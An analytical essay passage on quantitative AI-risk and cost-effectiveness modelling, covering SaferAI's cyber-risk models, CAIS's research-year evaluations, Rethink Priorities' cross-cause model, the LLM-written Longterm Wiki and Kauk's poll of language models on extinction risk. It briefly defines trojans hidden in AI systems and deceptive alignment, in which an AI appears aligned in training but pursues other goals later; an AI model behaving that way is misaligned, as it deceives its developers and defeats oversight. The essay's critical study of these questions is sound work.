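In two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the AI systems of late 2025 appear to reduce the risk. The language model did sometimes argue that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way. But Murray and colleagues think that part of the drop comes from the shape of its intervals. For quantities, they use a distribution whose mean is

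$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible values and m is the most likely one. Suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million, with limits of $0.5 million and $10 million. The mean is $2.4 million. If the language model then raises the most likely value to $1.2 million but narrows the limits to $1 million and $1.5 million, the mean falls to $1.2 million. Its best guess went up by 20%, and the expected damage halved. (The figures are invented.)

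### A mapping nobody has measured

The benchmark score is measured, but the step from that score to real attacks is an uncertain parameter based on opinion. The pilot's two groups had the same information about the 42-minute task and arrived at 42% and 28%. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that contest puzzles are isolated problems, while real malware development is messy and involves many connected ones. Running Cybench on more AI systems can't settle this disagreement, and Murray and colleagues concluded that building more such puzzles wouldn't help either.

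The team accepts that no objective data link benchmark scores to the inputs. It defends its mapping from scores to inputs on the grounds that the alternatives are worse or unavailable. Uplift studies are costly and can only measure existing AI systems, and nobody can run a realistic one on state espionage. Explicit numbers also let critics identify the exact estimate they reject. These are good reasons to write the mapping down, but they don't show that it is accurate, and the team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions.

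A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team's forum post about the models, argued that it would be better to describe an AI system to the experts and ask them directly to estimate the yearly damage. He doubted that one can learn much from benchmark scores about the potential impact of a system like Claude Mythos Preview. The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a single total doesn't show where the risk comes from. It agreed that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation, since some experts had found the benchmark tasks irrelevant to the steps they were estimating. It said it was adding other indicators, such as incident records and tests on simulated networks.

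The commenter's stronger point was that experts can agree on every narrow question and still disagree about the total, in which case the dispute is hidden in the modeller's equations. These models treat their inputs as independent and keep defences fixed, which leaves out some large effects. Attackers might try more often if success becomes more likely, and companies might spend more on defence as losses mount. The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI, with no working safeguards. Asking the same nine experts to estimate the total as well would have been an easy check. If their estimates had differed greatly from the model's, the team would have known to look for a missing input.

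GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* also turns evaluations of AI's hacking ability into risk estimates, and warns of high uncertainty because of its small sample. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes a similar conversion for bioterrorism, drawing on historical studies and forecasts as well as expert opinion. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, January 2026) proposes Bayesian networks, which SaferAI's models also use, to help with decisions about risk thresholds. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls for regular updates to threat models as new kinds of attack appear and the balance between attackers and defenders changes. That supports SaferAI's aim of making inputs easy to update, but testing the mapping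 requires data on what attackers actually achieve.

Murray and colleagues suggest two such tests. One is to publish predictions before an uplift study and compare them with its results. The other is to check predictions against security companies' records. One of the ransomware models predicts that when AI saturates BountyBench, the number of attacks per criminal group will rise enough for those companies to notice. If no rise appeared, the mapping or some other part of the model would be wrong. A rise would be weaker evidence for the model, because AI systems and criminal habits are changing at the same time, and it would be hard to show that one had caused the other.

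## Parameter documentation in cost-effectiveness models

SaferAI's models estimate how much damage AI might do. A funder choosing between projects needs a different number, the good that another dollar would do, and that takes further guesses. For a course that trains AI safety researchers, a model has to assume what the course costs, how many people it reaches, how it changes their later work, how valuable that work is, and what they would have done anyway. If the course costs C and has N participants, and Q is the value of one participant's future research, then

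$$\text{cost-effectiveness}=\frac{N\,(Q_{\text{with}}-Q_{\text{without}})}{C}$$

The organisers can look up C and count N, but nobody can observe what the same people would have done without the course. If a student would have become a safety researcher anyway, the difference is zero, however good the teaching was.

### Research years as a unit

In July 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published models of seven programmes meant to bring people into AI safety research. It measures their benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning field. The scientist works at peak productivity, works in the present and stays in the AI profession. The topic has to be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how AI systems can withstand inputs designed to fool them. Other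 work counts for more or less than this standard. Over a 60-year career, one person produces

$$Q=s\,a\int_0^{60} h(t)\,r(t)\,p(t)\,k(t)\,(1-\delta)^t\,dt$$

Here, s is a weight for the person's job and a is their ability. At time t, h is the share of a full working year spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity compared with the person's peak, and k is the probability of still working in AI. The discount rate δ makes later research worth less.

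The center gives a scientist a job weight of 1, a professor 10, and an engineer or PhD student 0.1. Each weight is the number of hours of a scientist's work the center would trade for one hour of that person's work. The definition is exact, but each weight expresses a preference, so two people can both apply the definition correctly and get different values.

The center estimates research years (QARYs) rather than the reduction in existential risk because this requires fewer strong assumptions, and because numbers of researchers and their topics are easier to check. But QARYs can compare only programmes that produce research, so they leave out work by politicians, lobbyists and military leaders. The center suggests setting an exchange rate between QARYs and other goods, but doesn't give one. A rate between QARYs and risk reduction would be needed to apply NunoSempere's funding threshold of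 $13 million per basis point of risk. One of the center's prize contests produces an estimated 390 QARYs per $1 million, so $13 million would buy about 5,000. The contest meets the threshold only if 5,000 QARYs lower the total risk by at least one basis point.

### The sheet and its dictionary

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) put its parameter definitions and values in a public spreadsheet, *Documentation of parameter values for CAIS's cost-benefit models*. One tab covers the input parameters for every programme CAIS evaluated, and another covers derived parameters, which the model calculates. A third, the "Tricky Concept Dictionary", has definitions and context for the most contentious or hardest-to-define parameters.

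Keeping inputs separate from derived values prevents a common mistake. For example, the model values a new PhD graduate at about 0.67 scientists, which it calculates by multiplying the chance of each job by that job's weight and adding the results. If a graduate has a 5% chance of becoming a professor, and professors have a weight of 10, that job contributes 0.5 of the 0.67. Someone who entered 0.67 as an input and later lowered the professor's weight to 3 would make the model inconsistent.

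A dictionary keeps disputes over definitions next to the values, whereas the objection to Cotra's algorithmic progress rate stayed in a comment thread. Several terms in the center's evaluations need a dictionary entry, including "attendee". At a social event, the center counted people who stayed for more than five minutes, but at a workshop it counted those who saw at least one complete presentation.

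A less obvious case comes from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a contest about trojans, which are flaws deliberately hidden in an AI system. The center rates trojans research at 10 times the relevance of adversarial robustness. It assumes that the scientists, professors and PhD students who enter already spend half their research on trojans and half on topics with a relevance of 0.1, so the average relevance of their work is 5.05. After the contest, 2% of their research shifts towards trojans, and the average rises to 5.15. That is correct if the 2% is drawn evenly from all their research, including the half already on trojans. Reading it as two percentage points moving from other topics to trojans would give 5.25, which doubles the gain. Because the gain is a small difference between two larger guesses, an error of 1% in either average changes it by half.

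### One social event, from cost to result

The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) covers a contest, a workshop and the ML Safety Social, held at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The social has by far the best result, at 150 quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) for $5,200. The evaluation calculates this figure in four stages.

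| Stage | What the stage adds | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cost and attendance | Each attendee's research gains 0.01 in relevance for 60 years | 180 | 34,000 |
| Jobs | Professors count for more, engineers and students for less | 400 | 77,000 |
| Ability and relevance | The gain in relevance rises to about 0.05 | 2,100 | 394,000 |
| Time | Productivity, people leaving AI, and the discount rate | 150 | 29,000 |

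Because the stages multiply, a reader can roughly reproduce the result by hand:

$$300\times 2.3\times 0.051\times 4.4\approx 150$$

The 300 is the number of attendees that the first stage implies, and 2.3 is their average job weight. The 0.051 is the gain in relevance, and 4.4 is the value of 60 years of research after the adjustments for time. The cost and the inputs behind these four numbers come from very different sources.

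| Input | Origin | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost | Budget, informed by recent events | Closest to measured |
| Number of attendees | Rough estimate, matched to survey answers | Surveyed |
| Attendees' jobs | Practitioners and the center's staff | Surveyed |
| Weight of each job | The center's judgement | Guessed |
| Topics before and after the event | Practitioners' beliefs, adjusted for consistency | Surveyed |
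| Relevance of each topic | The center's judgement | Guessed |
| Discount rate | The center's argument about how research topics grow | Guessed |

The word "surveyed" suggests stronger evidence than the center had. It asked people with experience of running such programmes and didn't track what attendees later worked on. It describes most of its assumptions as second-hand values that somebody supplied after "a short moment of thought". It also acknowledges that its method for estimating relevance isn't robust, and recommends comparing participants' research before and after a programme with that of a control group. This could replace the practitioners' beliefs with measurements, although the relevance of each topic would still be a judgement.

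The Center for AI Safety also published its code, and one reader used it to check the estimate for the social, then described the results in the comments on the evaluation. In the code, the average relevance of attendees' research rises from 0.206 to 0.2574. The reader traced most of the rise to a line that seemed to give 103 people a gain of 0.2 each and then spread the total over 400 attendees. But the model's attendance figures average only about 312. If 103 is a count of people, changing either attendance figure to match the other raises the benefit by 28%, to about 190 QARYs. If it stands for a quarter of attendees, the result doesn't change. The reader was more surprised by the size of the effect, about half a research year per attendee, and asked where the numbers came from. The code shows how the center calculated the gain, but not why it assumed that a quarter of attendees would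 change their research.

The center tested how sensitive its results are to some of the less contentious inputs. In one test it raised working hours by a factor of 1.8 and wages by 1.3, which makes labour 2.4 times as expensive. The social has fixed costs of $2,700. If these are all labour, they rise to $6,400, which exceeds the whole budget and leaves no money for guests, so the modelled benefit disappears. This result is weak evidence about the event's value, since an organiser would presumably spend a bit more. Relevance matters far more, as the center found that switching between two plausible views of it could change a programme's result more than a thousandfold.

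### The discount rate and the order of the programmes

The center values research a year from now 20% less than research today, though it also finds a rate of 30% plausible. It argues that new research topics often grow exponentially, so people who start early have more influence on the field. For example, it thinks mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI systems work internally, might now have 20% more researchers if it had begun a year earlier. Others might reply that safety research will be worth more later, because the most useful work requires more advanced AI systems to study. At the center's 20% rate, one research year today is worth six research years eight years from now. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable every year, it is worth 0.23 research years at that later date.

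At 20%, even an endless stream of research is worth only 4.5 years of research today:

$$\int_0^{\infty}0.8^t\,dt=\frac{1}{-\ln 0.8}\approx 4.5$$

The discount rate therefore explains almost all of the fall in the social's result from 60 years to 4.4. It reduces the value of student programmes even more, because students start their research later. The Center for AI Safety's *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* estimates that undergraduate stipends produce 340 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 390 for the trojan contest.

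The effect of replacing this one default is easy to approximate. Suppose contestants' research changes at once and the students' research starts seven years later, which roughly reproduces the fall in the published results for stipends when the center adds its adjustments for time. Changing only the discount rate then gives:

| Discount rate | Trojan contest, QARYs per $1 million | Undergraduate stipends, QARYs per $1 million |
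| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 830 | 1,600 |
| 20% (default) | 390 | 340 |
| 30% | 240 | 84 |

At a 10% discount rate, the stipends are twice as cost-effective as the contest, and at 30% they are about a third as cost-effective. A funder who copies the published ranking therefore also adopts the center's view of when research is most useful. The center publishes a graph of results at different discount rates, which is more informative here than the ranking.

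### A default that readers couldn't find

The center judges whether the programmes are worth their cost by comparing them with paying a scientist $500,000 to work on trojans for a year. It estimates that the scientist's work would produce 84 QARYs, or 170 per $1 million. Two readers wondered how one year of work could count as 84. Someone from the project explained that the scientist has 10 times the average ability and works on a topic with 10 times the relevance, which gives 100 before small reductions for time and productivity.

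The evaluation's text states the tenfold ability, but another reader couldn't find it in the code. Every ability variable in the parameter files was set to 1, as was the average the reader printed. With an ability of 1, the scientist would produce 8.4 QARYs, or 17 per $1 million. MLSS, a summer course the center had discontinued, produces 19 per $1 million. Paying the scientist is about nine times as cost-effective as MLSS if the default ability is 10, but slightly less cost-effective if it is 1. A value with this much influence should be in the list of inputs, where people look for it.

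In the evaluations, the scientist works on trojans, but the Center for AI Safety's introduction describes the same comparison as anomaly detection research. The comparison is also missing from the introduction's results table, although the text describes it as included.

### Rethink Priorities' model and its defaults

The center's models compare research programmes with each other. In November 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities released a cross-cause cost-effectiveness model, which compares work on global health, animal welfare and the reduction of existential risk. Its common unit is roughly a year of healthy human life per $1,000, with animal welfare converted into human terms.

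For existential risk, the user enters a project's cost, its effect on the yearly risk, and the chances that it works, does nothing or backfires. Other inputs are the yearly risk of extinction in each future era and the last year the model counts, which is 3023 by default. If the user extends the period far enough, further inputs appear for the speed at which people settle other star systems, the density of those systems and the population of each. Users can enter an input as a distribution by choosing a shape, limits and a confidence interval. The model then draws 150,000 Monte Carlo samples.

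Each part of the model takes its defaults from different sources. The global health figures come from evaluators such as GiveWell, with Rethink Priorities' own uncertainty added, and the animal figures come partly from its earlier research on moral weights. The model can also adjust for a funder's aversion to risk. One of the designers set the moderate level using her own intuition and a Twitter poll about saving either 10 lives for certain or 1,000 lives with some probability. Both options save the same expected number of lives when that probability is 1%, but about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted more than 5%. A poll of someone's Twitter followers is weak evidence, but readers who know the source can decide how much to trust the setting.

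The defaults for existential risk have the weakest support. Rethink Priorities originally wanted them to reflect the best evidence and expert opinion. Its staff couldn't agree on the values, so it kept moderate ones and told users not to rely on them.

Even with fixed inputs, the results for existential risk can be unstable. In each sample, the model randomly determines whether a catastrophe happens and whether the project prevents it, and in most samples the project makes no difference. If it prevents extinction in one sample out of ten million, a run of 150,000 samples has only a 1.5% chance of including that success. When the model counts a long future, its average result swings between positive and negative from one run to the next and stabilizes only after billions of samples. A user who changes a default and sees a different result can't be sure the change caused it.

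Rethink Priorities found that the speed of settlement and the time until extinction affect the value of the far future much more than anything else. The model's geometry explains why. If people spread in every direction at speed v, the volume they occupy grows with the cube of time. With ρ settled systems per unit of volume and n people in each, the life-years up to time T are

$$L=\frac{\pi}{3}\,\rho\,n\,v^3\,T^4$$

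Doubling ρ or n doubles the total, but doubling the speed multiplies it by 8 and doubling the time multiplies it by 16. For speed and time, the upper limits that a user chooses can matter more than the central values, because the rare samples near those limits contribute most of the expected value.

### How much of the future to count

One commenter thought that 1,000 years was far too short for anyone who gives equal weight to future generations, and several times too long for a common-sense argument about protecting people alive today. Rethink Priorities' team replied that it had been divided and had compromised, and that picking one view and sticking to it might be better. The criticism is fair, because a figure chosen as a compromise may suit neither purpose.

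An invented project shows how much this default matters. It costs $10 billion and lowers the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and the population stays at 10 billion. The life-years saved per $1,000 then equal the number of years that humanity can expect to survive within the period counted. If the yearly risk of extinction after the project is q, and the model counts T years, that number is

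$$Y=\frac{1-e^{-qT}}{q}$$

and if q is zero, it is T.

| Years counted | Life-years per $1,000, no later risk | Life-years per $1,000, later risk of 0.1% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,000 (default) | 1,000 | 632 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |

Extending the period from 1,000 to 10,000 years multiplies the result by ten if there is no later risk, but by only 1.6 if the risk is 0.1% a year. The 1,000-year default is therefore much too short only for someone who expects the yearly risk to become very low.

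In the longest argument in the comments, one critic claimed that the defaults undervalue work on the long-term future by a factor of more than 10²⁰, because surviving the present dangerous period could lead to the equivalent of 10⁷⁰ happy lives. Another reader answered that with today's population and lifespans, a future that large would require an extinction risk of about 10⁻⁶⁰ per century. The critic expected a much larger population and practically no risk once technology had matured, and added that such futures contain most of the expected value even if they are unlikely.

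The second reader replied that people rarely give astronomically low probabilities to things they don't understand, though some distributions would require them to. Under one power law, a future worth 10⁷⁰ lives is 10⁻⁴⁰ times as likely as one worth 10⁵⁰. But the reader admitted that the choice of distribution is fairly arbitrary. Under the log-uniform distribution, another common choice, the expected value depends mostly on the upper limit, which nobody knows how to set.

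Rethink Priorities' more practical answer to the critic was that users who expect settlement at close to the speed of light, or a quintillion minds around each star, can enter those values. However, the model can only represent growth proportional to the cube of time, and it assumes that future beings are as well off as people are now. Another user found that the website handled very large numbers badly.

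### Other objections to the defaults

A commenter noticed that, with the default values, preventing natural disasters was about as cost-effective as the two AI projects, although extinction from a natural disaster is extremely unlikely. Rethink Priorities saw nothing obviously wrong with this, because over 1,000 years much of the value of disaster prevention comes from smaller catastrophes that kill many people without ending humanity. But it agreed that users should put "very little trust in the default parameters".

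Commenters also questioned the default for a large AI project, which costs at least $8 billion and has a 3% chance of success. One thought that so much money should achieve more. Rethink Priorities replied that money may not help if the technical problem is too hard and may not be needed if it is easy, and that even a good solution would need political support. It conceded that the project should perhaps have a higher chance of making some difference and a lower chance that any difference it makes is good. Another commenter asked why this project was more likely to fail than a small one. Rethink Priorities agreed with the objection and expected to revise the example.

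Some objections were about the model's structure. It assumes that a project affects the risk for only a few decades, but a project that helped build a safe superintelligence might lower the risk permanently. The team suggested representing this by entering a very low risk after the next century. That works if the user thinks a safe superintelligence is coming anyway and the project only makes it slightly more likely. The model also has no category for outcomes that people survive but that are as bad as extinction, so probabilities from Aird's database or Carlsmith's chain that include a permanent loss of power don't belong in its extinction input.

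The model draws every input independently, and Rethink Priorities warns that a missing correlation could reverse its results. For instance, if projects are more likely to backfire in worlds where humanity would spread quickly through space, the expected value of reducing existential risk could be hugely negative. Choosing better default values for each input wouldn't correct for a missing correlation.

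The most important criticism was that Rethink Priorities underestimates how many people will keep the default values. A disclaimer doesn't help much, because someone with no opinion about the density of habitable star systems can hardly choose a better value. The critic proposed commissioning values from researchers who could explain them. Rethink Priorities accepted the point and suggested letting users switch between several sets of defaults based on different people's views.

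### After publication

Rethink Priorities promised an update within days that would let users run billions of samples. A contractor who had worked on the model later wrote code in his spare time that calculates some results without random sampling. He hadn't connected it to the model, because so much of the model's code assumes random samples.

The cover tab of the Center for AI Safety's sheet has no date or list of changes, so readers can't tell from it whether any value is newer than July 2023. Some entries were already going out of date when the center published them. The center had replaced MLSS with another course, and the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for high school students, was about to reduce its payments to participants. The center had asked Atlas's organisers to discuss its assumptions, but they were too busy. A commenter on the center's student evaluation later asked which inputs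 were evidence and which were the center's own views, and whether the center still used the approach.

The unit also changes over time, because a QARY is a year of research done in the present. At a discount rate of 20%, research done three years later is worth 0.8³, or 51%, as much. A programme that scores 100 QARYs in 2026 would therefore score about 51 on the 2023 scale. Anyone who adds a new programme to the old table has to convert its result first.

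Funders still make estimates like these. In the discussion of *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (2025), one commenter said that Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates when it advises donors who give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety. Michael Dickens, one of the designers of Rethink Priorities' model, also commented that nobody had made a particular kind of estimate, but withdrew the statement after another reader pointed out that NunoSempere had done much of that work in about 2021.

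## The Longterm Wiki, a list written and checked by language models

Most of the lists described so far went out of date because nobody had time to update them. Ozzie Gooen, who founded the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) in 2019, tried giving this work to language models. QURI makes estimation software such as Guesstimate, a spreadsheet whose cells can hold probability distributions. Gooen's Longterm Wiki covers AI safety and the long-term future. Language models wrote all of it, mainly through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

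According to *About This Wiki*, the Longterm Wiki has about 550 pages, some 80 of them on analytical models. The pages are meant to help funders, researchers and policymakers decide where the next dollar or hour of research should go. Gooen says a basic page costs $3 to $6 to add and a nicer one perhaps $10 to $30. At those prices, 550 basic pages would cost $1,650 to $3,300, and 550 nicer ones at most $16,500.

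The wiki's value is much harder to estimate. The project first estimated it at $15 million to $40 million a year, then cut that to $100,000 to $500,000. The bottom of the first range is 30 times the top of the second, so unless the two ranges measure different things, at least one of them was far too narrow. The plan covered two person-years of work. If that work cost $300,000 (an invented figure), one year's benefit would be 50 to 130 times the cost under the first estimate, but only 0.3 to 1.7 times the cost under the second, which might not be enough to persuade a funder.

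Gooen warned readers that Claude had estimated many of the wiki's percentages and letter grades, and that any number without a citation might well be its guess. He also suggested that people ask their own language model to summarise the parts of the wiki they care about. If the summary drops the citations, readers can't tell Claude's guesses from published estimates.

### Shared data files and automatic grades

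The wiki keeps its structured data in separate files. One has about 35 estimates, described as probability distributions for key variables. Another has about 50 disputed questions, with experts' positions on them. Keeping the disputes separate is sensible because merging the answers into one number would hide splits like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's study.

Pages can draw on these files, so correcting an expert's profile once corrects it on every page that displays it. Links use each entry's permanent identifier instead of its page address, so they keep working if the page moves. Software checks that every linked identifier exists and can list the pages that link to an entry. An editor who changes an estimate can therefore find other pages that may need changing, which nobody could do for Cotra's old algorithmic progress rate. This only works inside the wiki, and only for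 numbers that its authors linked rather than typed into a sentence.

The documentation also describes seven of the wiki's more than 20 automatic validation rules. Two keep the dollar signs and less-than signs in prices and limits from garbling the text. The other five check things like page syntax, links and diagrams. None of the seven compares a number with its source or with another number.

An automated grader scores each page from 0 to 10 on focus, novelty, rigour, completeness, concreteness and actionability, and combines these scores into a quality grade out of 100. The scale is meant to be harsh, and a score of 7 or more on any criterion counts as exceptional. A validation rule stops contributors from setting the grade themselves. Accuracy is not one of the six criteria. The closest is rigour, defined as "evidence quality and precision". A page could score well on concreteness by giving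 exact percentages that a language model had made up.

One page covers deceptive alignment, in which an AI system appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues different ones later. The page has a grade of 75, and its summary gives expert probability estimates ranging from 5% to 90%. The grade doesn't show whether this range reflects real disagreement or combines answers to different questions, as many ranges in Aird's volunteer-curated sheet would.

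### What a rating of 60 means

The wiki has its own model of how AI might change the world, with a parameter table of 22 root factors. A factor can have three ratings from 0 to 100, for how easily people could change it, how much it affects existential risk and how uncertain it is. Some rows are empty.

The Longterm Wiki's template for these entries has some good features. It asks for a list of what a factor includes, a list of what it excludes and the main debates about it. But it defines the uncertainty rating only as "How uncertain (0-100)". Suppose racing intensity, one of the wiki's example parameters, has a rating of 60. This could mean that

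- experts disagree about how intense the race between AI developers is now,
- nobody can predict how intense it will become,
- its effect on existential risk is unclear, or
- it is more uncertain than 60% of the other factors.

The rating has no operational definition, so two people who agree completely about the race could give ratings of 30 and 80 because they interpret the scale differently. There is also no reason to think that a rating of 60 means twice as much uncertainty as a rating of 30.

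Epoch AI, by contrast, gives its growth rates for training compute as a factor per year with a 90% interval. The top of the interval is 1.5 times the bottom for the largest runs, but almost 8 times the bottom for notable models since February 2022. Readers can see how much more uncertain the second rate is without anyone having to rate its uncertainty. They can also look up the source and dispute the method.

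None of the three ratings gives the level of the factor itself, so the table can show that racing intensity is important and uncertain, but not how intense the race is. A forecasting model therefore couldn't use any of these numbers as an input. They are better suited to ranking factors, though even a ranking depends on what the scale means.

Suppose a funder decides where to spend money by multiplying each factor's changeability score by its impact score. In an invented example, factor A scores 30 for changeability and 90 for impact, and factor B scores 60 and 50. If impact scores are proportional to risk, B comes out slightly ahead, with a product of 3,000 to A's 2,700. But if an impact of 90 stands for ten times as much risk as an impact of 50, A should come out ahead by a factor of five. The template's definition of the impact rating, "Impact on x-risk (0-100)", fits both readings.

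The empty rows are less of a problem than the ratings, because an empty cell shows that nobody has made an estimate, whereas a rating of 50 might be a considered judgement or a placeholder. An editor could make the existing ratings more informative by defining what 20, 50 and 80 mean, having several people or models rate each factor separately, and publishing the spread.

A page's automated grade can depend very little on its content, as the scores for the table's page show. The Longterm Wiki gives pages up to 15 points for structure, based on features such as length, tables and citations. This page gets no points for tables, although it consists of one, presumably because the software that counts tables doesn't recognise an interactive one. It also gets 0 out of 3 for citations, which seems fair. The points for the separate features add up to 3, but the page gives the total as 1.

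### Three values on the page of critical uncertainties

The Longterm Wiki's *AI Risk Critical Uncertainties Model* is closer to what a modeller needs. It identifies 35 uncertainties that could greatly affect AI risk. The page has a quality grade of 71 and was last updated on 28 December 2025. Its summary, written by a language model, gives a range of 10²⁶ to 10³⁰ FLOP for the training compute at which scaling breaks down, and a 10% probability of a treaty between the United States and China by 2030. The page also cites the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which AI researchers estimated the risk of human extinction. A reader can trace some of these three values much further than others.

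The summary gives no source next to the compute range. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, so the largest runs had already passed the bottom of the range months before the page's last update. If compute keeps growing by a factor of 5 a year, they will reach the top about 4.7 years after Grok 4, around the start of 2030, so the range mainly covers the next few years of growth. Before using the range, a modeller would have to know what counts as a breakdown, for example smaller gains from each tenfold increase in compute, or no gains at all.

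The treaty probability also appears in the summary without a source. Because it concerns a future event, it must be somebody's forecast or a model's guess, and given Gooen's warning, readers should assume it is a guess unless they find a citation. An entry would also have to define "treaty", since 10% might be too high for a binding agreement ratified by both countries but too low for a joint statement, which is much more likely.

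The survey answers are the easiest to trace, because the question's wording and the anonymised answers are both public. Anyone can check how many people answered and recalculate the median, or use the mean if they think it is more relevant. This doesn't show whether the researchers are right about extinction.

### More than 10,000 source checks

The wiki's most original feature is software that compares each record with one or more outside sources and returns a verdict and a level of confidence. The possible verdicts are that the source confirms the record, partly supports it, contradicts it, has newer information, or doesn't settle the matter. Two versions of the Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* show the results of two rounds of checks, the first dated March 2026 and the second dated May.

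| Verdict | March 2026 | May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed | 8,618 | 7,562 |
| Partly supported | 2,045 | 1,194 |
| Contradicted | 384 | 141 |
| Outdated | 22 | 28 |
| Unverifiable | 1,231 | 1,314 |
| Total | 12,300 | 10,239 |
| Stated accuracy rate | 96% | 98% |

The accuracy rate is more flattering than the rest of the table, because of how the wiki defines it:

$$\text{accuracy rate}=\frac{\text{confirmed}}{\text{confirmed}+\text{contradicted}+\text{outdated}}$$

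This rate leaves out records that a source only partly supports or that the software couldn't verify, which made up almost a quarter of the total in May. Counting partial support as a failure lowers the May rate from 98% to 85%, and counting unverifiable records as failures too lowers it to 74%. Each rate is reasonable for some purpose, but a visitor who sees "98%" will probably assume that only 2% of the records have problems.

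The improvement from March to May is also hard to interpret. The number of confirmed records fell by 1,056 and the total fell by 2,061, whereas correcting faulty records alone would have raised the number confirmed. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from removing bad records, which is often right but doesn't supply the correct values. Dead links, which the wiki counts as unverifiable, rose from 38 to 265.

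Even so, finding 141 contradictions among 10,000 records is more than a volunteer editor could easily do. We don't know how many errors the software missed. If it wrongly confirmed 2% of the records it passed, that would be about 150 errors, more than the contradictions it found. The confidence attached to each verdict can't tell us how many it missed, because it comes from the same process. Someone would have to check a random sample of confirmed records by hand, and a few hundred would be enough for a rough error rate.

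Most of the records on one page of the May results are also of the kind that least needs a registry of uncertain parameters, such as organisations' revenues and expenses, headquarters locations, and people's years of birth. One unverifiable record lists an organisation's founders as two strings of random-looking characters. These are apparently the founders' identifiers in the wiki's own database, so no outside source would contain them.

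A more basic limitation for uncertain parameters is that this method can't show whether a number is still a good estimate. It only tests whether a record matches its source, which works well for a collection of other people's estimates. OpenAI's superseded doubling time for training compute would still pass a check against the 2018 post. The wiki labels a record outdated when the source has newer information, and an old report usually has none. That may be one reason only 28 records had this label in May. Claude's own guesses can't be checked this way because they have no source.

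### What a model's guess adds

Those guesses might still be useful if they contained information that published estimates leave out. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) gives some evidence on this. On 6 November 2026, Kauk put one question to hundreds of language models through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many developers. After exclusions, he analysed answers from 241 models by 33 developers.

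Kauk asked each model for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", taking the question word for word from the 2023 survey that the wiki cites. Each model gave a probability, a 90% interval around it, the most likely cause and a short explanation. Kauk queried every model at each level of reasoning it offered, from none to the maximum, and repeated everything five times. The models had no web access. The 3,330 calls cost about $35, or roughly one cent each.

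| | AI researchers, 2023 | Language models, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number answering | 1,321 | 241 |
| Median | 5% | 10.0% |
| Mean | 16.2% | 10.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 0% to 70% | 3.5% to 15.8% |
| Standard deviation | 23.0 points | 4.6 points |

The language models' estimates vary far less than the researchers' do. The range of the models' estimates measures how much they differ from each other, not how far they might all be from the truth, so an entry of "10%, range 3.5% to 15.8%" would misleadingly look like one of the most precise published estimates of existential risk.

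If n estimates have errors of equal size, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as accurate as the average of this many independent estimates:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, 241 models give about as much information as ten independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, they give as much as two. Nobody can measure the correlation for a question whose answer is unknown, but it is probably high, because the models learned from much of the same text, including published estimates of this very risk, and developers use similar methods to shape their answers. In 18% of the explanations, the models referred to surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Kauk concludes that their answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. He also says that AI systems may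 convey a consensus on the risk that doesn't exist among humans.

Other results are harder to explain as an echo. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rises from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) to 13.2% at $16, though Kauk notes that price is an imperfect measure of capability. More reasoning barely changed the best guess, but the top of the interval was 2.7 percentage points higher at the maximum setting than at the medium one. Kauk leaves open whether capable models have begun to understand what they can do, in which case their estimates might partly reflect that understanding.

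Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, but they agreed more closely. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for later ones. The models may be converging on a better answer, but I think it more likely that they share more of their training data, since nobody can answer the question yet and developers have no correct answers to train on. Developers could test this by training a model without any published estimates of the risk and checking whether it still answered 10%.

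A single answer from a language model is partly chance. Kauk measured reliability as the share of the variation in answers that comes from lasting differences between models and settings rather than chance differences between runs. It was 0.54 for one run and 0.85 for the average of five. An uncited percentage that Claude wrote once while drafting a wiki page may be no more reliable than one of Kauk's single runs, and the reader doesn't know the prompt, the model version or the reasoning setting. Kauk published all of these along with the raw answers, so his 10% is a good entry for what language models answered in November 2026. It adds little as an estimate of the risk itself for someone who already knows the survey and Ord's 1 in 10.

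This test is limited because Kauk's models, unlike Claude Code when it wrote the wiki, couldn't look things up. Existential risk is also an unusually difficult case, because models have many published guesses to repeat and no outcome to learn from. Models may do better on narrower questions, and the model that stood in for SaferAI's experts at least gave probabilities similar to theirs. Researchers can score models' forecasts on questions that will be answered within a year or two.

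### The end of maintenance

According to a notice on the site, active maintenance ended in May 2026, the same month as the later round of source checks. The parameter table was due for review every six weeks, so by late November it had missed about four reviews. The May results show zero records that need rechecking, with the label "All up to date". That count will stay at zero as the records age unless someone flags records or reruns the checks. A last-checked date for each record is more useful here, because it stays accurate after maintenance ends.

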